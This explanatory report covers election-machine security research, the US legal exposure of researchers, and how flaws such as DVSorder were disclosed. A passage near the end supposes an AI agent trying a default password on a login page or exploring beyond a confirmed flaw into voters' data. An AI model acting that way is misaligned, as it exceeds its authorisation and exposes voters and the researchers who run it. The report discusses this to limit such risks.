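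Some of the machines examined are current. At DEF CON in 2025, a demonstration on a ballot-marking device from Georgia showed how an attacker could change what voters saw, the choices the machine marked, or the tally. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reports that an Auburn University professor had obtained the device through court-sanctioned access. When Gibson asked generally about vulnerabilities shown at DEF CON, Blake Evans of the Georgia secretary of state's office replied that the state's technology staff track them and that counties store their equipment securely.

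Secure storage does little against an insider with a key, and the printed ballot is only a partial safeguard because voters often miss mistakes on it. About 23% of registered voters live where everyone who votes in person uses one of these devices. Still, a successful demonstration shows only that an attack is possible. Philip Stark, a statistician who developed a method for auditing paper ballots, compares a vulnerability to a key under a doormat. The key being there does not mean that anyone has used it to open the door.

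### Published code in Switzerland and Australia

Publishing the source code lets researchers examine a voting system without having to find a machine, but the publisher can still attach conditions. In February 2019 Swiss Post released the code of an internet voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Anyone who wanted the code had to register and accept limits on when and how they could publish a flaw. Several security researchers objected to those terms, and a copy of the code soon appeared elsewhere. Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack a test version of the system for four weeks. About 3,200 people signed up, and none managed to change votes undetected.

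Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code without accepting the terms. On March 12 they announced a serious flaw in the shuffle, the step that mixes encrypted votes so that nobody can link them to voters. The system produces a mathematical proof that the shuffle has changed no votes, but the flaw would have let an insider who controlled the shuffle alter votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. Two other groups of researchers found the same problem independently. Swiss Post then said that the error had been discovered in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

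The flaw also affected iVote, the internet voting system Scytl had supplied to New South Wales, where online voting in a state election had just begun. The state's electoral commission confirmed this and arranged a patch, but argued that the machine concerned was not connected to other systems. Polling day was March 23, eleven days after the announcement. If the researchers had been required to wait two weeks, voters in New South Wales would have learned of the flaw only after the election.

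Later that month the researchers reported a second flaw in the Swiss system. The New South Wales commission said iVote did not have this flaw, but Teague later examined iVote's code and showed in November 2019 that it did. Swiss Post suspended its system and dropped the registration requirement when it published the code of a successor in 2021.

Teague also helped examine eVACS, the paperless voting system that about three-quarters of voters use in the Australian Capital Territory. One of her co-authors, Ty Wilson-Brown, had warned in 2018 that the system stored votes in the order people cast them, so someone who had watched the polling place could work out how some of them voted. For the 2020 election, the territory's electoral commission, Elections ACT, said it would shuffle the votes. But it made the code available only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement, so the researchers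 could not independently check whether the shuffle worked.

Elections ACT published the code for its next election in March 2024. In *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024*, Culnane, Conway and colleagues (2024) report that a weakness was immediately clear. They recovered the voting order for almost all the electronic votes of 2020. They also found that voting terminals did not check whether they were connected to the real server, so an intruder on a polling place's network could have read or changed votes. They think the auditors should easily have caught this.

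Both problems came from a shared software library. The researchers reported them to AdaCore, the company that maintains it, and explained the consequences to the electoral authorities. AdaCore fixed the library, and Elections ACT released a corrected version of eVACS in September 2024, a month before the vote. The researchers published their report the same month. In the public version, they blacked out the one real voter's preference they had used as an example.

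The seven months between the release of the code and the election left time to repair the flaws. If Elections ACT had published the code in September, the researchers might have found the same flaws too late for anyone to fix them. Culnane and colleagues urge the commission not to respond by hiding the code or the vote data again, because the flaws existed whether or not outsiders could see them. They also point out that nobody can confirm that the published code is what runs on the machines on election day. Even after a perfect review, voters would have no paper record to check.

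### Mojave Research and the unpublished federal reports

Source code alone would not have revealed many of the weaknesses that Mojave Research found in a Dominion system from Puerto Rico. In spring 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then led by Tulsi Gabbard, hired the small security firm, which had never tested an election system. ODNI asked it to copy a system that had run an election, without the vendor supervising. Mojave could see the equipment as officials had set it up, which made its test the most realistic of the five. Lyngaas reports in *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine* that the team worked for six weeks in the basement of Mojave's chief executive, Jason Wareham.

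Mojave found at least 12 high- or critical-severity flaws in commercial software on the system and exploited five of them. All were already known and had fixes available, some from well before the election. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* also describes reused passwords, disabled firewalls, poor cryptography and active cellular modems that gave access to software supposedly cut off from networks. Mojave found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses or changed votes. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because Mojave wanted another six months to a year to look more closely. It examined only one system in one jurisdiction. Its chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, suspects that other manufacturers have similar problems, but Mojave has not tested enough of their equipment to know.

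By the executives' account, ODNI officials asked Mojave to expand its team from about 10 people to 60, authorised follow-on work and provided money for equipment. But in October 2025, during a government shutdown, the firm received an order to stop.

ODNI has said that the contract ended because Mojave had completed its analysis. Wareham believes it ended partly because the firm did not support claims of a stolen 2020 election. He says ODNI officials told him that Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who advised President Trump and disputes the 2020 result, led the effort to remove Mojave and accused it of secretly taking money from the billionaire George Soros. Wareham, a Republican, denied the accusation in a declaration under penalty of perjury.

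Lyngaas reviewed the declaration and an email about the stop-work order. Reuters had separately reported that Olsen pressed Mojave to look for evidence of fraud and pushed for the firm's removal. ODNI's explanation is hard to reconcile with an authorised expansion. But much of the evidence for that expansion comes from Mojave, and Wareham concedes that he has no direct proof that White House officials ordered his firm's removal because of its findings.

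Mojave submitted its report in July 2025, and ODNI had not published it when Wareham and Gulati presented the findings at the Voting Village in August 2026. Liberty Vote, Dominion's successor, said it could not comment because it had never received the report. But Gulati said the company had told Mojave that it planned no changes before November. Mojave had recommended an emergency plan to make states update their software, but the government had not carried it out by June.

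Keeping the report secret did little to stop attackers, because the software flaws and their patches were already public. It mainly deprived election offices of a warning that their own systems might lack those patches. The DEF CON talk partly made up for this, but it came less than three months before an election and without the roughly 100 pages of evidence behind it. *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues* (Nickel, 2026) reported that researchers feared election deniers would use real flaws like these to support false claims. A full report published a year earlier, stating both the flaws and the lack of evidence of tampering, would have been harder to misuse.

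ODNI had produced a second report on voting machines itself, drawing on public and classified information. Three people familiar with the report told Reuters that White House officials had held it back for months (*White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near*, carried by the Miami Herald). The report reportedly found that many states used outdated systems and that software updates would make voting machines safer. It did not claim that anyone had changed votes. Some White House officials argued that publishing it would damage confidence, particularly among Republican voters, while others thought it did too little to support Trump's claims about 2020. ODNI officials had wanted to start repairs in late 2025, early enough to finish before the midterms.

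In July 2026 the White House released a large set of documents on election security. Its *Election Integrity* page presents them as proof that the government had long known voting machines were vulnerable to attack, but it mentions neither the ODNI study nor Mojave's. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote on July 2 that ODNI was also late with an assessment of foreign threats to the election, which was due by May 7.

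Federal examiners can tell a vendor about the weaknesses they find. One document in the July release describes tests of election software that CISA and Idaho National Laboratory carried out between 2019 and 2024. *Everything Trump’s Election Speech Did Not Prove* (Bower, Curlee and colleagues, 2026) reports that CISA notified the owner or operator of every product or network in which it found a vulnerability, and that vendors fixed many of the flaws before release.

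In 2025, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the results for the White House, without telling the vendor about any flaws. *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine* (Mannix and Clark, 2026) reports that CISA never acted on the request. One former official feared that the White House might save such findings to discredit election results it disliked. Researchers who accept government work of this kind should make sure the contract lets them notify the vendor and sets a date after which the findings can become public.

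### When manufacturers get the AI tools

Since May 2026, vendors have had another way to examine their own products. OpenAI offered two services to voting-system manufacturers registered with the EAC, as Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* reported at the time. Codex Security searches a developer's code for vulnerabilities, checks whether they are real and helps to fix them. Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified users OpenAI's more capable models for defensive work. OpenAI said in an October 20 update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it had also made the offer to state election authorities, that access was free, and that it was working with companies that provide other election services.

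A manufacturer's own search could find flaws that none of the five routes would reach. The manufacturer already has the source code, the build tools and engineers who know the product, and it can keep searching for months. It can also repair a new design before sending it for certification, when changes are cheapest. The benefit for the 2026 midterms was probably small. A manufacturer that started in May had a little over five months to get an approved fix onto its machines, and a state that first heard of the offer in October had two weeks.

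State authorities could use the models on websites and databases whose code they control, but probably not on voting machines, whose code the vendors keep private. Local offices may also lack the means to act on the results. Three-quarters of local election officials say their state or local government has not provided extra resources to replace lost federal help, according to the Brennan Center.

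Outsiders may learn very little about flaws that vendors find in their own products, because no independent finder sets a disclosure deadline. OpenAI's election announcement does not require manufacturers to publish results, and OpenAI did not say in it which manufacturers accepted the offer or what they found. The EAC's records may show that a certified system has changed, but a short description of a software update can omit that it fixed a security flaw.

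Some AI-assisted findings become public. In late October McLaughlin (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure*, reported that experts had used AI to find a bug in a logistics system that an independent election information agency relied on. States are in the best position to require similar disclosure for voting machines because they approve and buy the equipment. A state could require each manufacturer to report how many serious flaws its AI reviews had confirmed, which certified versions they affected and how many remained unfixed. The technical details could go in a confidential annex, as they did in California.

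## Legal protection for the researcher

Permission to examine a voting machine protects a researcher only from legal action by whoever gave it. A county that lends out a scanner cannot waive the vendor's copyright, and a vendor's promise not to sue does not bind a district attorney. The United States has no general law protecting good-faith security research, so researchers rely on several narrower rules, and someone protected by one may still face a claim under another.

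### Contracts and licences

The first obstacle is often the contract between a county and its software vendor. These contracts commonly forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates from the finished product. A researcher who never accepted those terms generally cannot break them, but the county can, so a vendor that objects to a study may pressure the county first, or accuse the researcher of inducing the county to break its agreement.

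Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement or click "accept" on licence terms have much less legal freedom. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence term that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might otherwise have permitted the work. An exemption from a statute therefore does not release a researcher from a contract. Breaking a contract is normally a civil matter, but defending a lawsuit can cost more than an academic or a hobbyist can pay.

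A researcher who buys a used machine avoids the county's contract but may still face a dispute over the software. The buyer owns the hardware, but the vendor may argue that it only licensed the software and that the licence did not pass to the new owner. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), an appeals court accepted a similar argument about second-hand copies of a design program. The researcher should keep the bill of sale, because the copyright exemption for security research can depend on having acquired the machine lawfully.

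### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software in a ballot scanner is copyrighted, so bypassing its encryption can violate the law even if the researcher never sells or shares a copy. The copyright owner can sue for between $200 and $2,500 per act. A violation is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for financial gain. Congress included an exception for security testing, but it requires the permission of the computer's owner, and researchers have long considered it too uncertain to rely on.

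Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can add temporary exemptions to the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015) contained the first broad exemption for security research. It covered devices "primarily designed for use by individual consumers (including voting machines)", as well as land vehicles and some implanted medical devices. IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015) explains that the Librarian delayed the exemption by 12 months so that other agencies could review it, but did not apply the delay to voting machines. This was the only condition specific to voting machines, and it let researchers start a full year before the 2016 presidential election.

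The exemption's restriction to consumer devices was still awkward for election equipment. A touchscreen that a voter uses is somewhat like a consumer device, but a high-speed scanner in a county office is not. In 2017 the computer scientists Felten and Halderman, who had both studied voting machines, asked for a wider exemption. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, by their lawyers at TLPC, a University of Colorado clinic, describes the case. The two scientists objected to the restriction because they thought it kept researchers away from larger systems, including voting machines. They also objected to a condition that the research break no other law, because breaking an unrelated rule could then bring copyright liability as well.

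The researchers won most of this in two stages. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the restriction to particular kinds of device, and in 2021 replaced the condition about other laws with a warning that the exemption is no defence against claims under them. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 rule, in effect since October 28, 2024, kept the exemption. The exemption covers any computer program and no longer mentions voting machines. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, and must act solely for good-faith security research.

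That exemption is still in force in December 2026 and will probably continue. The Copyright Office lists security research among its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026). On October 28, the Register announced that she intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to the office's page on the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewal would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Librarian has not yet made the final decision, so researchers whose projects will run into late 2027 should check the outcome.

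The exemption protects bypassing a digital lock but not distributing tools for doing so, which the DMCA prohibits separately. A finder runs little risk under this law by describing a flaw in a scanner, but more by posting a program that unlocks the scanner, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorisation, and obtain information. In 2020 Congress amended it to expressly cover computers that are part of a voting system, which removed doubts about whether it applied to machines that never connect to the internet. Companies can also sue under the Act, generally if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that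 sum.

Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms of use might count as exceeding authorisation. The Supreme Court largely rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but the search broke department rules. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, and not by using permitted access for a bad reason.

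The decision helps a researcher who uses a legitimate account to look for flaws, but not someone who logs in with a password found in a manual, because that person had no right to access the system. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can restrict access or whether a contract or written policy can do so too. A county that allows the public to use a website but forbids security testing on it could still argue that testers have no right to access it.

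In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy takes its definition of good faith from the copyright exemption. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a system, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. Demanding money from a vendor in return for silence does not qualify.

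The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a vendor from suing, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It is part of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which the department can rewrite without Congress. Anyone planning a test should read the current version of the manual's section on the CFAA and keep a copy. *Van Buren* covers less but is a firmer protection, since only the Supreme Court or Congress can change it.

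### Voatz and its researchers

Voatz, a Boston company, made a phone voting app that West Virginia offered to some overseas voters, many of them in the military, in the 2018 midterms. During that election the company noticed what it considered an attack and reported it to state officials, who passed the report to the FBI. The US attorney who announced the investigation in October 2019 said that nobody had broken into the system and no votes had changed. News reports linked the activity to a University of Michigan course on election security. No prosecution became public, but other researchers learned that studying the app could lead to an FBI investigation.

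Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT took precautions when they analysed the voting app Voatz. They took the Android app apart and built their own imitation of the company's server so they never had to touch the real one. A law clinic run by Boston University and MIT advised them. Because they feared retaliation, they reported their findings anonymously through CISA, which put them in touch with the company and election officials. In February 2020 they published *The Ballot Is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could see or change the vote, and that someone who controlled the server could change votes. An eavesdropper on the network might be able to infer a voter's choice from the size of the encrypted messages.

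Voatz replied on the day of publication. It said that the researchers had used an outdated version of the app, had never connected to the company's servers and had imagined how those servers worked. It also accused them of acting in bad faith to disrupt elections. The complaint about the servers was Voatz's best argument, because it identified a real limit on what the MIT group could prove. But the group had avoided the real servers as a precaution, since connecting to them without permission might have exposed the researchers to prosecution.

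An audit by Trail of Bits soon countered that argument. Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, which had funded mobile voting trials, had hired the company and given it the source code. In March 2020 the firm reported 79 findings, about a third of them high-severity, and confirmed the vulnerabilities that the MIT group had described. West Virginia had already decided not to use the app in its primary. Also in March, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, stopped working with Voatz because of how Voatz had treated researchers.

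That September, Voatz filed a brief in *Van Buren* supporting the government. It argued that companies can get the testing they need from people they have authorised, and that the Court should not read the CFAA as protecting unauthorised research. Dozens of security specialists signed a public letter opposing the brief. Voatz had a reasonable point about live elections, when a test can look like an attack. But its own history weakens the rest of its argument, because the audit it had paid for largely vindicated people it had not authorised, whose work it had publicly dismissed.

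The Court adopted the narrower reading of the Act nine months later. That reading would probably help a researcher who, like the MIT group, downloaded a public app and stayed off the server. It would be less help to someone who probed the server during voting.

### State law and the arrest of Hari Prasad

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and *Van Buren* does not bind state courts when they interpret those laws. A county prosecutor could therefore bring a case that federal prosecutors would decline. Georgia nearly made this risk much worse. In 2016 Logan Lamb, a security researcher, discovered and privately reported that a server at Kennesaw State University, which then helped run the state's elections, exposed the registration records of more than six million voters. Another researcher found files still exposed the following March, and the FBI investigated but found no violation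 of federal law. In 2018 the legislature passed a bill that would have made unauthorised access a crime even where it caused no harm. Governor Nathan Deal vetoed it after researchers and technology companies objected.

State election laws add their own offences, such as tampering with voting equipment or entering a secure storage area. Where the state controls access, a local official's consent may not protect a researcher from prosecution. In 2024 a Colorado jury convicted Tina Peters, a former county clerk, over a scheme that let an outsider copy the county's voting system under another person's name. The charges mostly concerned deception and official duties, not research, but they arose from access that she had allowed as clerk. A researcher should ask both the county and the state election office for written permission.

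Ordinary criminal law, including the law on theft, applies to how a researcher obtains a voting machine. Hari Prasad, an engineer in Hyderabad, asked India's Election Commission to let him demonstrate weaknesses in its electronic voting machines. The commission halted a demonstration in 2009, citing the manufacturer's intellectual property. In early 2010 an anonymous source lent Prasad a machine, which he studied with a team that included J. Alex Halderman and the Dutch technologist Rop Gonggrijp. In April they published their findings, showing that someone with brief physical access could change results. On August 21 police arrested Prasad at home on suspicion of involvement in stealing the machine, drove him to Mumbai and pressed him to name the source. A magistrate who saw no sign of dishonest intent granted him bail a week later.

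Voatz called researchers hostile, but nobody in the MIT group was jailed, as Prasad was. The difference is due in large part to how each team got its material. Anyone could download the Voatz app, while Prasad had a government machine and would not name his source. An American in his position would also face serious legal trouble, because the copyright exemption would not cover a machine acquired unlawfully, and states punish people who knowingly receive stolen property. India's election commission had also left researchers no lawful way to examine the machines. If election authorities do not allow such examinations, some of the evidence about their machines will come from people who cannot say where they got one.

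### Defamation and trade-secret claims

A researcher who publishes a report can be sued over what it says. A true statement is not defamatory, and many states let defendants seek early dismissal of weak suits over public debate and sometimes recover their costs. The greatest danger is claiming too much. A researcher who shows that an attacker could change votes on a scanner has evidence for that statement, but not for the claim that the vendor allowed an election to be stolen. Fox News's settlement with Dominion shows how expensive a false claim of that kind can be. Stating carefully that there is no evidence of an attack therefore protects the researcher as well as the voters.

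Trade-secret law restricts researchers less than vendors' letters sometimes suggest. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is not an improper way to learn a trade secret. Getting the secret from an employee who has promised to keep it can be improper. The riskiest material is therefore source code that a vendor or state has shared in confidence, or that somebody has leaked. The Act also protects people who disclose a secret confidentially to a government official or a lawyer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law, and a programming error may not be one.

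Vendors can send a threatening letter even when their legal case is weak, as Diebold and Sequoia did in the 2000s. A researcher who has kept dated notes, proof of purchase and written permissions can answer such a letter much faster.

### Testing a vendor's safe harbor by its wording

A vendor's safe harbor can remove some of these risks. A fairly good example is the *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* of Enhanced Voting, which makes software for delivering ballots and reporting results. The company promises to treat research as authorised if the researcher makes "a good faith effort to comply". It also promises not to pursue or recommend legal action. The promise not to recommend it is useful because a company that cannot sue could otherwise encourage a prosecutor to act. Researchers can report anonymously and may publish after waiting at least 90 days.

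The policy's exclusions could get a researcher into trouble. The promise does not cover unlisted services, including connected ones, or systems made by the company's suppliers, and a tester may not be able to tell where one company's system ends and another's begins. The policy also excludes physical testing, so it would be a poor model for ballot scanners, for which physical access is often the main concern. As in CISA's sample policy, third parties can still sue, and a county that runs the software has made no promise.

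A researcher who uses AI could easily break two of the terms. Researchers must not send "a high volume of low-quality reports", which is what an unchecked model produces. They must also stop testing once they establish that a flaw exists or encounter any sensitive data, and must not disclose that data to anyone else. An agent that keeps exploring after confirming its first flaw breaks this rule. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent may disclose a voter's details just by reading them.

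Dominion, now Liberty Vote, reserved the right to change its disclosure process without notice. Such clauses are common, but they make a safe harbor hard to rely on in a study that takes months. A researcher could argue that the terms in force on the day of the test still apply, but might have to do so in court. It is better to save a dated copy of the policy and ask the vendor to confirm in writing that later changes will not apply to work already done. If the vendor refuses, the researcher at least knows before testing starts how far the safe harbor can be relied on.

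### The SECURE IT Act

A bill in Congress would turn some of these promises into law. Representatives David Valadao, a Republican, and Chris Deluzio, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 6315, the *SECURE IT Act* (2025), on November 25, 2025. It would have the EAC run a five-year pilot programme in which vendors could offer their machines and source code to researchers who had passed background checks. Researchers would report flaws to the vendor and the government and keep them confidential for a fixed period.

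The safe harbor would cover both the research and its later publication. The law would treat both as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, which neither *Van Buren* nor the Justice Department's policy does. It would also exempt both from section 1201. Vendors in the programme would not start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of its rules, or bring claims for getting around technical locks.

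The bill's protection would be much stronger than a vendor's own policy, since the vendor could not withdraw it. But it would cover only research done under the programme, and vendors could decline to join. Someone who bought a scanner at a surplus sale would not be protected. The bill does not mention defamation or trade secrets, and it does not limit claims by a county that owns the equipment. It would also exempt flaws found in the programme from the Freedom of Information Act, so if a researcher chose not to publish, a journalist could not get the details from the federal government by request.

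Congress has enacted only the proposal's requirement for penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system. Senators Susan Collins and Mark Warner introduced a Senate version of the proposal in May 2025, and its testing requirement became section 6805 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Collins's office announced the new law as allowing researchers to search for vulnerabilities. In practice, manufacturers and accredited laboratories manage the tests, according to the EAC's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026), and the agency had already required them since late 2022. The section contains no disclosure programme or safe harbor, so it changed almost nothing for independent researchers.

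H.R. 6315 has stalled. In June 2026, Congress Docket still listed the bill's last action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) had predicted trouble because neither sponsor sits on the lead committee, and a nearly identical bill from 2024 had not advanced. The next intelligence bills do not appear to offer a way round the committee. The Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no such programme among its sections. CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* reported that the election amendments to the House version concern foreign threats, overdue reports and protection for intelligence analysts. Unless Congress acts first, H.R. 6315 will lapse when the session ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

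### AI agents and public election data

Researchers are on fairly safe legal ground when they download cast vote records that a county has published and have an AI agent analyse them on a private computer. The agent does not bypass any access controls or enter anyone else's system. Researchers can find serious flaws this way. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) used only publicly available information to show that records from some Dominion scanners revealed the order in which people had voted. The flaw affected equipment in parts of 21 states. The researchers did not need a machine from a vendor, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. State ballot-secrecy and privacy laws may still apply to anyone who works out how a named person voted.

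The risk rises when the agent works on a live website. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from public pages probably does not violate the CFAA. But LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, because hiQ had accepted terms of use that banned automated collection. The law is less settled when a site exposes private records to anyone who changes a number in a web address. A jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer in 2012 after an associate used this method to collect email addresses from AT&T. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

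An agent can reach such records without anyone planning it. Lamb found the Georgia data after a simple script, meant to collect documents from a public site, downloaded gigabytes of files. An agent that meets a login page may also try a default password, and if the password works, the agent has bypassed an access control. The CFAA requires intent, so the person who started the agent could argue that nobody told it to do this. Courts have said little about that defence, and it would be weak if the person had told the agent to find a way in. A researcher can reduce the risk by restricting the agent to named sites, giving it no means of logging in, limiting how fast it sends requests and keeping a full log. The speed limit matters most on election night, when too many requests could take down a results page.

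These laws and promises do not bind the company that provides the AI model. Providers' terms commonly restrict hacking and interference with elections, and an automated filter may flag testing that a county has permitted. The provider could suspend the account during a disclosure, cutting off access to the researcher's records, or hand over its logs under a court order. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber can resolve the question of permission with OpenAI, but it cannot authorise testing of a county's website. Running an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer avoids most of the problems with the provider, though the model's licence may include its own restrictions.

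The copyright exemption does not fill this gap. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Copyright Office refused to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The Office concluded that the obstacles researchers had described, such as losing their accounts, did not come from section 1201. A safe harbor for testing AI models would have to come from the providers or from Congress. For election work, the researcher should get written permission from both the system's owner and the model's provider before the agent starts, and check that both permissions describe the same test.

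## Whom to notify

A researcher with a confirmed finding and a clear legal position must still decide whom to notify. For most software, the vendor is the obvious choice. In an American election, the officials who approve a fix and the local offices that install it also need to know, partly because some of them can reduce the harm before a fix exists.

| Recipient | What it can do with a report | What limits it |
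|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Confirm the flaw, write a fix, warn its customers | It may play the flaw down, and it needs approval for a fix |
| Coordinator (CISA or CERT/CC) | Find other affected vendors and publish an advisory | It can decline the case |
| Certifier (the EAC or a state examiner) | Approve a fix, warn officials, withdraw approval | It may not know who uses the system |
| State election officials | Tell counties which precautions to take | They may not pass the report on |
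| Local election offices | Change settings, hold back data, install a fix | Many have few technical staff and no contact point for researchers |
| Voters | Take their own precautions and press officials to act | They cannot fix the system, and attackers learn of the flaw when they do |

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) distinguishes disclosure, which is telling a vendor about a new flaw, from notification, which is telling the people who run affected systems about a flaw that their vendor or the public already knows. Finders often confuse the two. A vendor usually has a way to receive reports, but there may be hundreds of operators who have never dealt with a researcher. The best-documented American election case, DVSorder, required both within a few weeks.

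### The DVSorder flaw

Some Dominion polling-place scanners give every ballot an identifying number that is supposed to look random, so that published ballot records do not show the order in which people voted. Crimmins and colleagues found that the numbers followed a predictable pattern, so anyone with the records could put the ballots back in that order. The flaw could not change any votes, but someone who had stood behind a neighbour in the queue might be able to find the neighbour's ballot.

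A local office could prevent this without new software by removing or replacing the numbers before it published the records. But once an office had released the original records, no later patch could protect the people in them. Places in at least 11 states had already published such records when the researchers found the flaw. Local offices therefore needed the warning most, and they needed it before they published their results from the November 2022 midterms.

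### From July to October 2022

The researchers found the flaw in early July and contacted CISA within days. They had reason to expect help, because CISA had just coordinated a report from two of them, J. Alex Halderman and Drew Springall, on Dominion's ImageCast X. But on July 22 CISA declined to coordinate this one and advised them to contact Dominion. Dominion had recently filed several prominent defamation suits, so the researchers wanted a careful legal review first, and a month passed before they contacted the company.

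They called Dominion's chief executive on August 22, which they count as day 0, and sent a letter the next day offering to help and warning that they might publish after 30 days. Dominion acknowledged the letter on day 7 and did not communicate with them about the flaw again.

On September 2, day 11, the researchers notified CISA and the EAC, neither of which had heard about the flaw from Dominion. They asked both agencies to help them reach the offices that used the scanners. The EAC replied that it had no complete list of those offices. CISA at first offered to introduce the researchers to state officials, but on day 28 it sent only a link to a public contact page run by the National Association of State Election Directors.

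On October 10 (day 49), 29 days before the election, the researchers wrote to the election directors of 21 states, which they had identified using data from Verified Voting, a non-profit that tracks voting equipment. On October 14 (day 53), they told the public through a website that also offered free software for cleaning the records.

CISA and Dominion caused much of this delay, but the researchers also caused some of it by waiting 38 days after writing to the federal agencies before writing to the states. If they had written to everyone on September 2, the states would have had six weeks to warn counties before publication instead of four days. A letter to 21 state offices might have leaked, but the researchers had already concluded that warning the local offices would in effect make the flaw public.

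### Where the warnings failed

No federal agency could say who used the scanners. The EAC's records cover only the users of federally certified systems, and some states do not require that certification. California is one of them, according to its Secretary of State, whose office tests systems against the state's own standards. Even a fully accurate EAC list would therefore be incomplete. In 2022, a non-profit had the most useful list of users.

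Dominion knew who its customers were, and it wrote to them twice without telling the researchers. On September 9, it advised offices to follow local law and consult their lawyers before releasing ballot records, but it did not mention a flaw. Crimmins and colleagues point out that those lawyers would probably have relied on Dominion's earlier assurances that the records were safely shuffled. On October 7, Dominion wrote that a researcher "has claimed" to have a method for revealing how the system shuffled the records. The wording suggested that the problem affected only one series of its software, although the researchers had found it in every version they could check.

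The EAC issued its own advisory the next day. It was franker than Dominion's and explained that an attacker might learn how a particular person had voted. But it described the flaw as affecting ballot images, which are scans of the paper ballots, and didn't mention cast vote records. It referred offices back to Dominion for precautions. The two advisories thus described the flaw differently, and neither included instructions for dealing with it. The EAC (2022) later added a preface saying that it had used "vulnerability" in a technical sense and that the issue could not affect results.

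The researchers could have corrected both notices if anyone had shown them a draft. A finder can reduce the risk of such errors by attaching a one-page customer notice to the first report that explains the affected models, the harm and the precaution in plain words. The vendor may still rewrite the notice, but the finder can then send the original to the states.

The researchers forgot to notify Puerto Rico and Canada, where officials also used the scanners. The researchers' own website listed Puerto Rico as affected. They blame the difficulty of running such a large disclosure without a vendor or coordinator. That is fair, but a written list of every affected place would have caught the error.

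Only two of the 21 states asked the researchers follow-up questions or told them what they planned to do. Jurisdictions in at least Alaska, California and Georgia published vulnerable records that November.

### San Francisco

The researchers had named San Francisco as an affected city in their letter to California's chief of elections, but the state did not tell the city. On election day San Francisco began to publish vulnerable records. Halderman wrote to the city's elections department through its online contact form and then on Twitter. He received no reply, and over the next few days the city published more of these records.

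San Francisco began to deal with the problem only after Halderman (2023) emailed the city's Elections Commission in January. The commission investigated the flaw on its own and voted in March to ask Dominion and the government agencies why nobody had warned the city. Dominion had sent the elections department its October notice, but the commission complained that the notice did not acknowledge the flaw. In its *Draft Letters* (2023), the commission asks the agencies "by what mechanism" the department should learn about such vulnerabilities in future.

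Even then the city did not fully fix the problem. In its March 2024 primary it removed the identifying numbers from one part of the records but left copies elsewhere. The incomplete removal matched the advice in Dominion's newer manual. A finder therefore needs to check what an office does after the warning, which is easy when the flaw is in data that anyone can download.

California had handled another warning about Dominion equipment much better that summer. When CISA published its advisory on the ImageCast X in June 2022, it briefed state and local officials and updated its web page on false rumours, according to WISH-TV's *Federal review says Dominion software flaws haven’t been exploited in elections*. The California Secretary of State passed the news to county officials in *CISA Advisory* (2022). Two cases are too few to show why the state acted differently, but state staff probably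 find it easier to forward a federal advisory than a letter from a university. When CISA declined to coordinate the disclosure of DVSorder, the researchers lost its authority as well as its contacts.

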